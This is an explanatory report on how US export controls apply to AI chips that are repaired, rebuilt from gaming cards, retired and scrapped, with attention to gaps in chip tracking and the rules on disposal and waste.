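Some modules will be sent back more than once. The BlueLM team found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and kept them out of large training runs. Refurbished modules may therefore account for more than their share of later returns.

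### License Exception RPL

License Exception RPL ("servicing and replacement of parts and equipment") lets a company ship controlled goods without applying for a license if it meets certain conditions. It covers replacement parts, repaired goods going back to their owner, and replacements for whole defective machines.

License Exception RPL covers controlled AI chips. eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, as current in July 2026, lists it among the few exceptions available for 3A090 and 4A090 goods bound for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or for companies with a parent in Macau or an embargoed country. An H200 that BIS licensed for China could therefore qualify for replacement under RPL, unless its license required a new license for replacements.

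The November 2026 rule amended the part of the regulations that contains RPL and, Morrison Foerster reports, removed several other license exceptions. Exporters should check the current text before relying on RPL. They also need to check the end-use controls, which have their own lists of permitted exceptions. BIS changed one of those lists in April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing*.

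The main conditions for replacement parts are in eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, as current in August 2026:

- Each new part must replace one old part and may not improve the machine. An operator can't use a repair to turn an H100 into an H200.
- The original equipment must have been lawfully exported or reexported, or made abroad with authorized parts. A supplier that didn't make the original shipment must confirm that it was authorized.
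- Someone must destroy the old part abroad or promptly return it to the supplier.
- Companies may not use RPL to build up a stock of spares abroad, though they may replenish a stock that BIS authorized along with the original equipment.

A GPU module fits the definition of a part fairly well, since the rule gives a circuit board with components mounted on it as an example. Replacing a whole server is harder because the server must be defective or otherwise unusable, not merely worn out, and for most destinations the supplier may charge only for transport and labor.

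These conditions matter more now that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license for Malaysia and the four other countries in the November rule. Before that requirement, a supplier sending a replacement H100 to an ordinary Malaysian company generally didn't need RPL, so it had no duty under RPL to account for the failed chip. If RPL is still available there, a supplier that uses it has to get the old module back or have it destroyed.

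The limit on spares makes advance replacement harder, because advance replacement depends on having modules near the customer. Nvidia could probably stock its own depot in Singapore under the November rule's exclusion for American-headquartered companies, if it filed the required reports. A Taiwanese-owned depot would probably need a license for its stock. RPL also authorizes only exports and reexports, so a supplier sending a module from a Malaysian depot to a Malaysian customer might need a different authorization.

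License Exception RPL comes close to requiring a chain-of-custody check. A company that reexports a replacement part must make sure that the machine being repaired reached its current location legally under US law and is still being used legally. A second owner who asks for a replacement may therefore have to explain how it got the server, which may be difficult if all it has is a one-line invoice from a broker.

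But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns little from the exchange. If the new module ships from the United States, the export filing shows that the exporter used License Exception RPL, while a module shipped from a depot in Singapore requires no US filing. Some exporters apply for licenses they don't need, which at least leaves BIS with an application. BIS's *How to use License Exception RPL* mentions hundreds of applications a year for servicing and replacement, and gives valves and pumps as examples.

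RPL has stricter recordkeeping requirements for certain explosives detectors, concealed-object detectors and military items. For each repair, the exporter must record what it replaced, where, and who received the equipment, and keep a certification that the old item was destroyed or returned. These requirements don't cover AI chips. BIS could extend them to chips and add serial numbers, which are not among the records now required.

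Such a certification would be useful because an operator could report working modules as failed, claim to have destroyed them abroad, and sell them after the replacements arrived. If an operator with 100,000 GPUs claimed 1,000 failures a year instead of a true 450, the claim would not look absurd against published failure rates. Requiring operators to return the old modules would prevent this, as long as the depot tested them and checked that they were genuine.

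### China's repair shops

Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, but independent companies repair them. Two of these companies, both in Shenzhen, said that about a dozen small companies offered repairs, BNN Bloomberg reported in July 2025. Both said they mostly repaired H100s, which the United States banned from sale in China before their launch. They also worked on A100s and other models. Buying, selling and repairing these chips is legal in China.

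One of the two companies had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and began work on AI chips in late 2024. Demand was so strong that its owners set up a new company, which repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. In 2025, the other company switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them, and said it could handle up to 200 a month. Their work included diagnosing faults in circuit boards and memory, repairing fans and replacing broken parts.

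The first company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, and the second charged about 10% of the GPU's original price. A new server with eight H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, was likely to cost more than 1 million yuan, or more than 125,000 yuan per GPU. Repairing an H100 was therefore much cheaper than replacing it, even with a slower chip.

The number of repairs gives a rough idea of how many chips were in use. At full capacity, the two companies could repair 8,400 chips a year. If all 12 companies had the smaller one's capacity, they could repair 28,800. Industry sources said a GPU generally ran for two to five years before needing repair, so 20% to 50% of the chips in a long-established fleet would need repair each year. The last row of the table instead uses the 3.3% a year implied by GPU faults in the 32,000-GPU training job.

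| Share of chips repaired each year | Implied stock from 8,400 repairs | Implied stock from 28,800 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17,000 | 58,000 |
| 20% | 42,000 | 144,000 |
| 3.3% | 255,000 | 870,000 |

These estimates vary too widely to establish how many chips smugglers have brought into China. They are consistent with Grunewald and Fist's median of 140,000 for 2024, but also with much smaller numbers. The repair companies gave their maximum capacity and had a reason to exaggerate it. Repairers see only broken chips, so they may overestimate how often chips fail. Some of the A100s entered China lawfully, since Nvidia sold that model there for over two years before the ban.

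The H100s are better evidence of diversion. H100s were never lawfully sold in China, so if a business that mostly repairs them has enough work to set up a separate company, there must be a sizable number in the country. The trade may have grown since 2025, as the H100s that arrived in 2023 and 2024 have aged.

### Refusing to service diverted chips

A manufacturer learns from a warranty claim where one of its chips is, or at least where the claimant says it is. If Nvidia sold a module to a server builder for a customer in Malaysia and a company in Shenzhen later asks for a replacement, Nvidia can refuse and has a reason to question the Malaysian customer. If Nvidia knew that the chip had been diverted, US law would require it to refuse.

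The repair companies' customers evidently disagreed with an Nvidia spokesperson, who told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". If a fifth of an owner's H100s failed each year and each repair cost $2,800, repairs would average $560 per GPU per year, less than 2% of the roughly $35,000 per GPU that new servers cost in the 2024 Thai order. If nobody could repair the chips, the same failure rate would cost the owner about $7,000 per GPU per year.

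Independent repair therefore removes most of the financial penalty for losing Nvidia's warranty, though some chips will be beyond repair and useful only for parts.

A smuggler can also get around a refusal to replace a failed module by sending the module back to the front company that bought it. The front company files the claim from Malaysia, where the serial number matches the original sale, and then ships the replacement to China. The integrator would have no reason to object unless it visited the site.

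A complete lack of claims may be more revealing. The Malaysian shell company that bought 2,400 H100s for a customer in China should have had about 11 failures a year even at Delta's low rate. If failures were independent, the chance of none in a year would be about 1 in 50,000. For an operator with only 200 GPUs it would be about 41%, so the test works only for large buyers. A lack of claims could also have an innocent explanation, such as servers still in storage or a contract with an independent repairer. The seller would notice it too late to stop the first shipment, but could question the buyer's next order.

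## Can AI hardware be rebuilt from gaming cards and scrapped servers?

Unlike ordinary repair, which leaves a GPU on its own board, rework moves the processor or its memory to a different board. This can turn a gaming card into a server card or salvage parts from a dead accelerator for a working one. Workshops in China do both, and hobbyists elsewhere fit old server modules into ordinary computers.

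Whether a workshop can add memory depends on where the memory is. On a gaming card, separate memory chips surround the GPU, so a new board with room for more of them can double the card's memory. An H100 has its memory inside the same package as the processor, so a workshop can move that package to another board but can't ordinarily add memory.

The repair shops that Gamers Nexus visited built some cards with more memory than Nvidia's versions. One man Gamers Nexus staff met in mainland China thought that removing a GPU and preparing it for a new board was no big deal. The outlet describes these businesses as repair shops that sometimes work on restricted GPUs, not as an organized part of the smuggling trade. Such a shop has little reason to ask where a card came from or to record its serial number.

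### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

The best-documented conversion takes the RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, from 24 to 48 gigabytes of memory. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB to 48GB AI card* reports the costs, drawing on a demonstration by a Russian technician known as VIK-on. A kit with a new board and cooler costs about $142 in China, and twelve extra memory chips at $24 each bring the upgrade to $430. VIK-on paid less by taking memory from defective cards. Adding a 4090 at its launch price of $1,599 brings the total to $2,029. Finished cards sold for about $3,320, which leaves roughly $1,300 for labor, failures and profit, or less if the workshop paid more than the launch price for its 4090s.

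A workshop needs a new board because the original 4090 board has memory on only one side. Nvidia makes no 48-gigabyte 4090, as a commenter in the forum thread *Gamers Nexus 3 hour investigative video on GPUs* points out, so the shop has to find a board elsewhere. The board in one such card closely resembled those of Nvidia's previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*. The card also needs altered firmware, the software built into it. According to TechSpot's *Modders upgrading Nvidia RTX 5080 cards 32GB VRAM*, the modders probably use information that came out after hackers broke into Nvidia in 2022.

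Rework also changes the card's shape so that several fit side by side in a server. A large gaming card is too thick for this, but the rebuilt version is two slots wide and has a single fan that blows hot air out of the back. Deltia's Gaming's *RTX 4090 48GB VRAM Modded GPU In China Tested* reports noise of up to 65 decibels, which would be unpleasant at a desk but hardly matters in a data center.

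Some of the buyers are small cloud companies. TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* reports that a 48-gigabyte RTX 4090D cost about $2,500, compared with $7,000 for Nvidia's own 48-gigabyte workstation card. The 4090D is a slower 4090 that Nvidia designed for China. The article also gives a rental price of $0.03 an hour for a rebuilt RTX 4080 Super, but that would barely pay for the electricity, so it is a poor guide to what these cards earn.

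By August 2026, TweakTown's *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM spotted in China's second-hand GPU* described the conversions as an established part of China's second-hand market. Older cards also sell, and KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, found workshops charging about 960 yuan to upgrade a customer's RTX 2080 Ti, a card from 2018.

| Gaming card | Original memory | Rebuilt memory | Reported price of a finished card |
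|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 GB | 22 GB | About $500 |
| RTX 4080 | 16 GB | 32 GB | About $1,480 |
| RTX 4090D | 24 GB | 48 GB | About $2,500 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 48 GB | About $3,320 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 96 GB | Under $4,000 (one listing) |

The last price is doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* reports that the modified card is listed at 65% of the price of an unmodified one. The capacity is possible, since Nvidia sells a workstation card with 96 gigabytes and the same type of chip, but a workshop would have no obvious reason to triple a card's memory and then charge less than the unmodified card costs.

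The RTX 5090, which went on sale in 2025 at $1,999, is now the main target for conversion. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* describes a factory that moves the chips and memory to custom server boards. The cheapest cards in the United States passed $5,000 in September 2026, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). By late October, custom cards started at $8,500 and Nvidia had reportedly stopped production. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), which summarizes a Tom's Hardware report, gives an estimate of thousands of conversions a day but notes that it is based on leaked footage.

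Rebuilt cards are also resold. Some Chinese data centers take apart their 48-gigabyte 4090Ds, refurbish them and sell them as new, according to Tech Critter's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D 48GB dumped by Chinese data centers*. The buyer of a card sold as new may therefore be its third owner.

### Server modules in ordinary computers

Adapting a server module takes much less work. One version of Nvidia's V100, an accelerator from 2017, plugs into a server-board socket that few other computers have, so used modules are cheap. Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now* (2026) describes a 16-gigabyte module that cost about $100 and an adapter to an ordinary PCIe expansion slot that cost another $100.

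The rebuilt hardware is useful for running small models. DEV Community, a site for programmers, reports that an adapted V100 produced 130 tokens (pieces of words) a second with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 90 for AMD's RX 7800 XT gaming card. In *I Put a Datacenter GPU in My Gaming PC for £200*, Molnar (2026) paired an adapted V100 with an RTX 4080 and ran a 27-billion-parameter model at 32 tokens a second.

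A V100 server module fitted to a PCIe card loses its fast connection to other GPUs. The University of Tübingen's *V100* (2026) lists that connection at 300 gigabytes a second in a server and 32 gigabytes a second through PCIe. Tom's Hardware's *$200 'socketed' Nvidia AI GPU for servers hacked into a PCIe card* also warns that a V100 will work with up-to-date software for only a limited time.

A seller on the Chinese marketplace Goofish has offered a similar adapter for the H100, according to Wccftech's *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA's Top H100 AI GPUs*. The listing doesn't prove that the adapter works well. If the adapter does work well, a scrapped eight-GPU server could supply GPUs for eight separate computers, even if its baseboard no longer works.

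### How does rebuilt hardware compare with an H100?

The table uses manufacturers' peak figures. The speed row is for 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit running totals, a common setting for training.

| | V100 on an adapter | RTX 4090, 48 GB | RTX 5090 | H100 in a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 16 GB | 48 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 1,008 | 1,792 | 3,350 |
| Speed (trillion operations/s) | 125 | 165 | 210 | 989 |
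| Connection to other GPUs (GB/s) | 32 | 64 | 128 | 900 |
| Price per GPU | About $200 | About $3,320 | From $8,500, before conversion | About $35,000, with its share of the server |

For running models, the extra memory matters most. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes, which fits on a rebuilt 4090 but not on an ordinary one. The rebuilt card has to read all 35 gigabytes to produce each token for a single user, so its memory bandwidth limits it to about 29 tokens a second, against 96 for an H100. It therefore offers 30% of the speed for about a tenth of the price, though its buyer still needs a server to put it in. The H100's speed advantage grows when it serves many users at once, because its faster arithmetic then matters more.

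Rebuilt cards are much weaker at training. The H100 is six times as fast as a 4090 at the arithmetic in the table, and the gap widens when GPUs work together. Suppose eight GPUs train copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. After each step they must average about 14 gigabytes of corrections, so each GPU sends about 25 gigabytes and receives as much. At full speed, this takes about 0.05 seconds over the H100's connections and 0.8 seconds over the 4090's. Operators can make the exchanges less frequent by processing more data per step, so a few servers full of gaming cards can still train a small model or adapt an existing one, but thousands of these cards would be a poor substitute for an H100 cluster.

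Nobody has published failure rates for a large fleet of rebuilt cards. Buyers get no warranty from Nvidia and can't tell who did the soldering. In Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 4090 gets cooked beyond salvation*, a repairer failed to revive a 48-gigabyte card because connections buried inside its board had broken. One case isn't enough to estimate how often rebuilt cards fail, but at a tenth of the H100's price, an operator can afford to keep spares.

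### Which gaming cards need a license?

The October 2023 chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts most gaming cards from category 3A090. A chip is outside the category if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800 and it is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A data-center chip falls under 3A090.a at a TPP as low as 1,600 if its performance density, which is its TPP divided by its area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92.

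| Gaming card | TPP | Performance density | In 3A090 as a gaming card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4080 | 3,120 | 8.2 | No |
| RTX 5080 | 3,600 | 9.5 | No |
| RTX 4090D | 4,710 | 7.7 | No |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 6.3 | No |
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | 8.7 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 8.9 | Yes |

Nvidia evidently designed the two D models to stay just below 4,800. Workshops rebuild them anyway. *Chinese Firms Equip GeForce RTX 5090D with Blower-Type Coolers for AI Workstations*, by AleksandarK, reports this for the 5090D.

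The 2023 rule created a lighter procedure for the few gaming chips above the limit, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Under License Exception NAC ("notified advanced computing"), an exporter could notify BIS 25 days before shipping to China, and BIS could then allow the shipment or require a license. Club386's *This is what Chinese AI RTX 4090 looks like* calls the result a ban from November 17, 2023, and says Nvidia rushed a large number of 4090s into China before then. A 4090 in a Chinese server may therefore have arrived lawfully. A 5090 is more suspicious because Nvidia launched it after the rule and sold the 5090D in China instead.

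NAC is in the same part of the regulations as the repair exception RPL, so the November 2026 rule may have changed NAC too. BIS's summary of that rule doesn't mention gaming cards. A shop in Bangkok that imports 5090s could need a license or an exception it didn't need before.

Adding memory does not change a card's TPP, which measures only arithmetic, but moving the chip to a server board might change its classification. Every card in the table has a performance density above 5.92, so each would belong in 3A090.a if it counted as a data-center product. A workshop that designs a board for server racks and advertises it to cloud companies has arguably made a data-center product. But the classification arguably belongs to the chip, which Nvidia designed and marketed for games. The wording allows both readings, so an exporter of rebuilt 4090Ds would be wise to ask BIS for a ruling.

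Rebuilding gaming cards could bring them under the new control on remote access if it changes their classification. According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers goods in 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z categories. About 1,790 RTX 5090s reach its threshold of 12 million TPP. A data center with 10,000 RTX 4090Ds has about 47 million TPP, but none of it counts toward the threshold unless rework has changed the cards' classification.

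### What would a register lose?

A register keyed to board serial numbers loses track of a GPU once a workshop moves it to another board. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming cards* describes factories that keep the GPUs and memory and sell the bare boards and coolers second-hand. The register would then track an empty board with a genuine label, while the GPU ran elsewhere under a new number or none. Someone could also buy these boards to show inspectors in place of missing cards, and they would be more convincing than copied labels.

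An adapted server module keeps its own board and serial number, so it would still be identifiable from a register of modules but not from a register of servers.

An identifier inside the chip stays with it when the chip is moved to a new board, but tracking requires one that identifies the individual chip, not just the model. Tom's Hardware's account of the 48-gigabyte 4090 describes a device ID that is embedded in the chip and that the firmware checks at startup. IDs of this kind normally give only the model, so an inspector could use one to confirm that a strange card contains a 4090 chip, but not to determine which one. Nvidia's UUID is more specific, though it survives rework only if the software derives it from the silicon and not from data stored on the old board. Altered firmware might also report a false UUID. The cryptographic keys in H100s and newer data-center GPUs are much harder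 to fake, but Nvidia doesn't offer the same attestation for ordinary gaming cards.

Scrap is also hard to track because software can't read a GPU on a dead board. Until someone moves the GPU to a working board, the only usable number is the one on the label. Nvidia's production data could link that number to the identifier in the silicon, but the link would have to be in the register before the board went to a workshop.

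A register should therefore not close an accelerator's entry when its owner sells it as scrap. The seller could list the board numbers and name the buyer, who would then be responsible for the GPUs until someone destroyed them or reported them on new boards. Certified destruction would close the entry. Bare boards need only a note that the GPU is gone, and loose gaming memory is too common to be worth listing.

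### Are consumer cards worth tracking?

If the footage of RTX 5090 conversions is representative, workshops would convert 60,000 cards a month, taking "thousands" a day to mean 2,000, its lowest natural reading. Based on the training speeds in the table above, 60,000 cards equal about 12,700 H100s, slightly more than the monthly average in Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of chip smuggling for 2024. But that many cards would cost about $510 million at October's starting price, and factories can't sustain that rate for long if Nvidia has stopped making the card. A few minutes of video also can't show whether a factory works at the same pace every day.

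The case for tracking individual gaming cards is weak even if the estimate is right. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly to people who play games, and a student who sells a 5090 on eBay is unlikely to file a report. Workshops that strip smuggled cards would not file one either. BIS has also approved some sales to China of the H200, which has more than twice the 5090's TPP and is far better suited to large clusters.

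Bulk purchases are easier to see and more informative. A distributor knows when one customer orders 500 RTX 5090s, and a data center knows when it installs them. Reports from distributors and data centers, limited to cards above 4,800 TPP, would give officials leads to investigate without requiring households to report. They would miss buyers who collect cards a few at a time from shops, like the dealers Gamers Nexus described in the United States.

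## What happens to AI chips when a data center retires them?

Operators usually retire an accelerator while it still works, because they want its electricity and floor space for a newer one. At the Delta supercomputer's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, about 97% of a fleet's original GPUs would still be in place after six years. GPU faults in one large training job suggest a higher rate of 3.3% a year, but even then 82% would remain.

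An old GPU is cheap to run. An H100 and its share of an eight-GPU server draw up to about 1.3 kilowatts, which costs roughly 10 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operator with spare power can keep running the chip as long as customers pay somewhat more than that. An operator with no spare power has to compare the chip with what a newer one could do on the same supply. One megawatt can run about 1,230 A100s or about 550 of the Blackwell GPUs in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, and the Blackwells together would do about 3.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. Replacing the A100s leaves the operator with more than a thousand working chips per megawatt to dispose of at once.

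### How long do chips stay in service?

Cloud companies publish an estimate of how long their servers last because they need one for depreciation, which spreads a machine's cost over its useful life. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. A longer estimate therefore raises reported profit even if nothing in the data center changes.

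| Company | Earlier estimate | Latest reported estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years | 5 years for some servers and networking equipment, from January 2025 |
| Meta | 4 to 5 years | 5.5 years for most servers and network equipment, from 2025 |
| Alphabet | 3 or 4 years | 6 years |
| Microsoft | 3 or 4 years | 6 years |

The Amazon and Meta figures come from Hudson Labs, with the Amazon figures taken from its *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. theCUBE Research describes the move to six years at Alphabet and Microsoft in the first half of the 2020s. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft made a further change in July 2026. That change may not have extended the life of its servers, because a data center also includes buildings, cooling and power equipment.

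Amazon lengthened its estimate of server lifespan from five years to six in 2024, citing better hardware and software, according to Behind the Balance Sheet, a newsletter on company accounts. A year later it shortened the estimate for some equipment, citing the pace of AI development. *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings* (Usvyatsky, 2025) put the expected effect on 2025 operating income at $0.7 billion. In the same month, Meta lengthened its own estimate, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs. These estimates are a poor guide to when a particular chip will leave its rack, because two companies that buy much the same hardware reached opposite conclusions and because the figures cover ordinary servers and network switches as well as accelerators.

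The investor Michael Burry thinks companies replace this hardware every two to three years, and estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia answers that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years, based on how long they have seen them stay in use, the National Law Review reports. Investment researcher Chris Brightman also considers five or six years too long, according to Fortune (2026). Brightman counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital.

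That test shows whether the purchase paid off, but not when the owner will switch the chip off, because by then the purchase money is spent and switching it off saves only the running costs. Rajgopal similarly points out that a chip can keep working and still have been a bad investment. For tracking, the date the chip goes out of use matters more, and the evidence favors the longer estimates of that date. Microsoft stopped renting out its V100 machines in September 2025, about eight years after Nvidia introduced the chip, though Microsoft may have bought the last of them much later.

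### Where retired chips go

An operator often moves an accelerator to lighter work before disposing of it. A cluster that trained large models can switch to running models that are already trained, and later to non-urgent overnight jobs. theCUBE Research expects this reuse to continue, though it thinks Nvidia's faster release cycle will shorten the chips' accounting life to about five years. The chip's owner stays the same, so nobody outside the company needs to know about the move.

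A data center that no longer needs a chip can sell it, trade it in with a vendor, or return it to the lessor if it was leased. Operators also keep a few retired servers for spare modules. Dead or unsalable equipment goes to a recycler, and some owners shred working equipment because they don't trust anyone to erase the data on it.

According to Rajgopal, Meta never sells its chips. If that is right, an accelerator with a Meta asset tag on a second-hand marketplace would need an explanation, unlike one from a cloud company that routinely gets rid of old servers.

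### An IT asset disposition job

Suppose an operator in Ohio retires 100 eight-GPU servers and hires an IT asset disposition company. Contracts differ, but a careful job goes roughly like this:

1. **Inventory.** The operator lists the servers by serial number or asset tag and marks the drives that held customer data.
2. **Removal.** Technicians disconnect the servers and take them out of the racks. They may pull the drives and shred them on the spot.
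3. **Transport.** The crew loads a truck, locks it with a numbered seal, and writes the number on the shipping papers. Staff at the other end check that the seal is intact.
4. **Reconciliation.** The disposition company scans every server and compares the result with the operator's list. Someone has to explain each difference before the job continues.
5. **Wiping.** Technicians erase any remaining drives and reset the settings stored on the server's boards.
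6. **Testing and grading.** They run diagnostics and sort the equipment by condition and likely price.
7. **Resale or destruction.** Working servers go to buyers, whole or in parts, and the rest goes to a shredder or a specialist recycler.
8. **Settlement.** The operator receives a report on each item, certificates for what the company wiped or destroyed, and usually a share of the sales.

Reconciliation is the strongest custody check in this process, but it generally matches the serial numbers of servers, not of the GPUs inside them. If someone in the warehouse removed one GPU module from each of 100 servers, all 100 serial numbers would still match. Testing would reveal the empty slots, but by then the disposition company would be reporting a loss from its own warehouse.

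The operator can prevent this by using software to record all 800 GPU serial numbers before turning the power off. After that, someone has to open the cases or reconnect the machines to get the same list.

### Standards for data and waste

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the best-known guidance on erasing equipment, SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. The current version, Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. According to NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* bulletin, the guidance now focuses on how an organization should run an erasure program. For most technical details, it refers readers to IEEE 2883, an engineering standard, or to National Security Agency specifications.

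In their public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard say their concern is the recorded data, not the object that holds it. They distinguish three levels of erasure: "clear" overwrites data through the device's normal interface, "purge" prevents recovery even in a laboratory but may leave the device usable, and "destroy" makes the device unusable. They recommend a certificate for each device that lists its maker, model, serial number and method of erasure, with the name and signature of whoever checked the result. The certificate should give the device's next destination only "if known".

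This concern largely doesn't apply to accelerators, because their main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The draft counts such memory as a storage medium but advises most organizations to focus on storage that keeps its contents. A GPU module also has a little permanent memory for firmware, but a technician can deal with that quickly. The disposition company may therefore issue a signed certificate for a $200 drive but none for the eight GPUs in the same server, each worth many times as much.

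Three private programs certify the companies that handle retired hardware. R2 and e-Stewards mainly cover responsible reuse and recycling, and NAID AAA covers data destruction. All three send in auditors, so a certified company is more likely to keep usable records.

| Standard | Who runs it | Main purpose | Where tracking ends for a working accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-88 | NIST | Keeping data confidential | When any data on it is gone |
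| R2 | Sustainable Electronics Recycling International | Safe reuse and recycling | After testing, when it goes on sale for reuse |
| e-Stewards | Basel Action Network | Keeping toxic waste out of poorer countries | At sale as working equipment |
| NAID AAA | i-SIGMA, a trade association | Secure destruction of data | When any data on it is gone |

R2 requires a recycler to track hazardous materials and untested equipment through its buyers, sometimes through several. Tracking can end once a server passes its tests. That makes sense for environmental protection, because a working server isn't waste, but it is backwards for export control, because smugglers want working chips.

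The Basel Action Network has also tested recyclers' promises by hiding GPS trackers in about 200 discarded printers and monitors and handing them in across the United States. It reported in 2016 that roughly a third went abroad. An outside investigator could hide trackers in retired AI servers too, though a refurbisher who opens each case would probably find them.

### How Morgan Stanley lost track of its equipment

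A 2016 case shows what can go wrong when the owner hires one company and another does the work. Morgan Stanley Smith Barney, Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm, was closing its main data centers in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. The details come from *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), a settlement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

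Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience destroying data. Under the contract, a specialist that the order calls IT Corp A would wipe the equipment and resell it, and Morgan Stanley would receive 60% to 70% of the proceeds. IT Corp A kept a database of every device, which Morgan Stanley could have opened at any time but did not monitor.

Early in the job, the moving company stopped using IT Corp A and began selling equipment to IT Corp B without telling Morgan Stanley. Database updates and certificates of destruction stopped. IT Corp B instead issued "certificates of indemnification", which meant only that it had taken possession of the equipment and the risk of losing it. The moving company emailed these to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction and billed for data wiping that no one had done. IT Corp B's name was on the letterhead, but Morgan Stanley did not review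 the documents. The following year, it lowered the moving company's risk rating from moderate to low.

The moving company handled about 4,900 devices, many of which held no data, and 8,000 backup tapes. In October 2017, a consultant in Oklahoma alerted Morgan Stanley that hard drives bought in an online auction still contained its data. The bank later recovered 14 more drives, and 13 of them held at least 140,000 pieces of customer information. Most of the drives are still missing. The only evidence that the 8,000 tapes were destroyed is an email from IT Corp B, which said it had sent them for incineration under a different lot number.

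In another, more innocent case in 2017, the moving company certified that 61 servers had been destroyed, but Morgan Stanley's rules required a certificate identifying each of their 244 drives. The serial numbers on the new certificate did not match Morgan Stanley's list because each drive had several, and the two companies had recorded different ones. Since the drives no longer existed, Morgan Stanley had to ask the manufacturers to confirm that the numbers belonged to its drives. Records for accelerators can have the same mismatch, because the module, board and server each have a serial number.

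Morgan Stanley agreed to pay $35 million. The SEC's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022) reports that the firm discovered 42 branch-office servers were missing when it compared its own records. The firm needed no technology for this check, only two lists to compare.

The case came to light because the buyer in Oklahoma could see from the data whose drives they were and had a reason to complain. A GPU sold the same way would contain no customer files, and its buyer would have no idea that the first owner believed it destroyed. The SEC's case also rested on rules that protect customer information. If the moving company had sold only accelerators, those rules would not have applied, and the loss would have been a contract dispute between Morgan Stanley and its mover.

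### Scrap that crosses a border

Circuit boards contain enough gold and copper that recyclers ship them long distances to specialist smelters. Much of this trade needed no government's permission until January 1, 2025, when the Basel Convention's *E-waste Amendments* took effect. The treaty, which covers international shipments of waste, now requires prior informed consent for all electronic waste, hazardous or not. According to the Basel Convention, the new entry for non-hazardous waste includes components and shredded fragments.

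Under this procedure, the exporting country notifies the importing country and any country on the route, and the shipment must wait for written consent. Everyone who takes charge of the waste signs a document that travels with it. The recycler must then confirm that the waste arrived and, later, that disposal is complete. Few other rules require anyone to tell a government that electronic equipment has reached the end of its life. But these documents describe waste by type and weight, so a notification for 13 tonnes of scrap servers would not show whether they included any GPUs, or which ones.

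The United States is not a party to the convention. Members generally may not trade such waste with nonmembers without a separate agreement, so the Recycled Materials Association predicted far fewer export markets for American scrap in *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025*. An EU regulation reproduced by EurLexa also requires notification and consent for trade in this waste between the European Union and other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with its own waste agreement.

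Used servers generally don't count as waste if they still work and have a buyer who will run them, so most second-hand accelerators are outside these waste rules. This gives exporters a reason to describe scrap as working equipment. A smuggler trying to avoid the license for working chips has a reason to describe them as scrap, but would then need the waste permit. China has banned solid waste imports since 2021, so importing H100s labeled as scrap would break Chinese law, though trading the same chips inside China is legal.

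### Are scrapped chips still under US export rules?

Retired chips are probably still export-controlled in most cases. The US Export Administration Regulations classify a chip by its design, and the 3A090 criteria make no exception for age or condition. A faulty H100 has the same total processing performance rating as a new one, and a dead board may carry a GPU that a workshop can reuse. Selling such boards to a scrap dealer in Shenzhen would require a license, just as selling new ones would.

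An exporter could reasonably treat a chip as ordinary scrap once its silicon is in fragments, because the fragments can't compute anything. The EAR have long drawn a similar line for old weapons, which count as scrap once they have been crushed, cut or mangled beyond restoration. Applying that standard to accelerators would mean breaking the silicon itself. Snapping a board in half or cutting off its connectors would not be enough.

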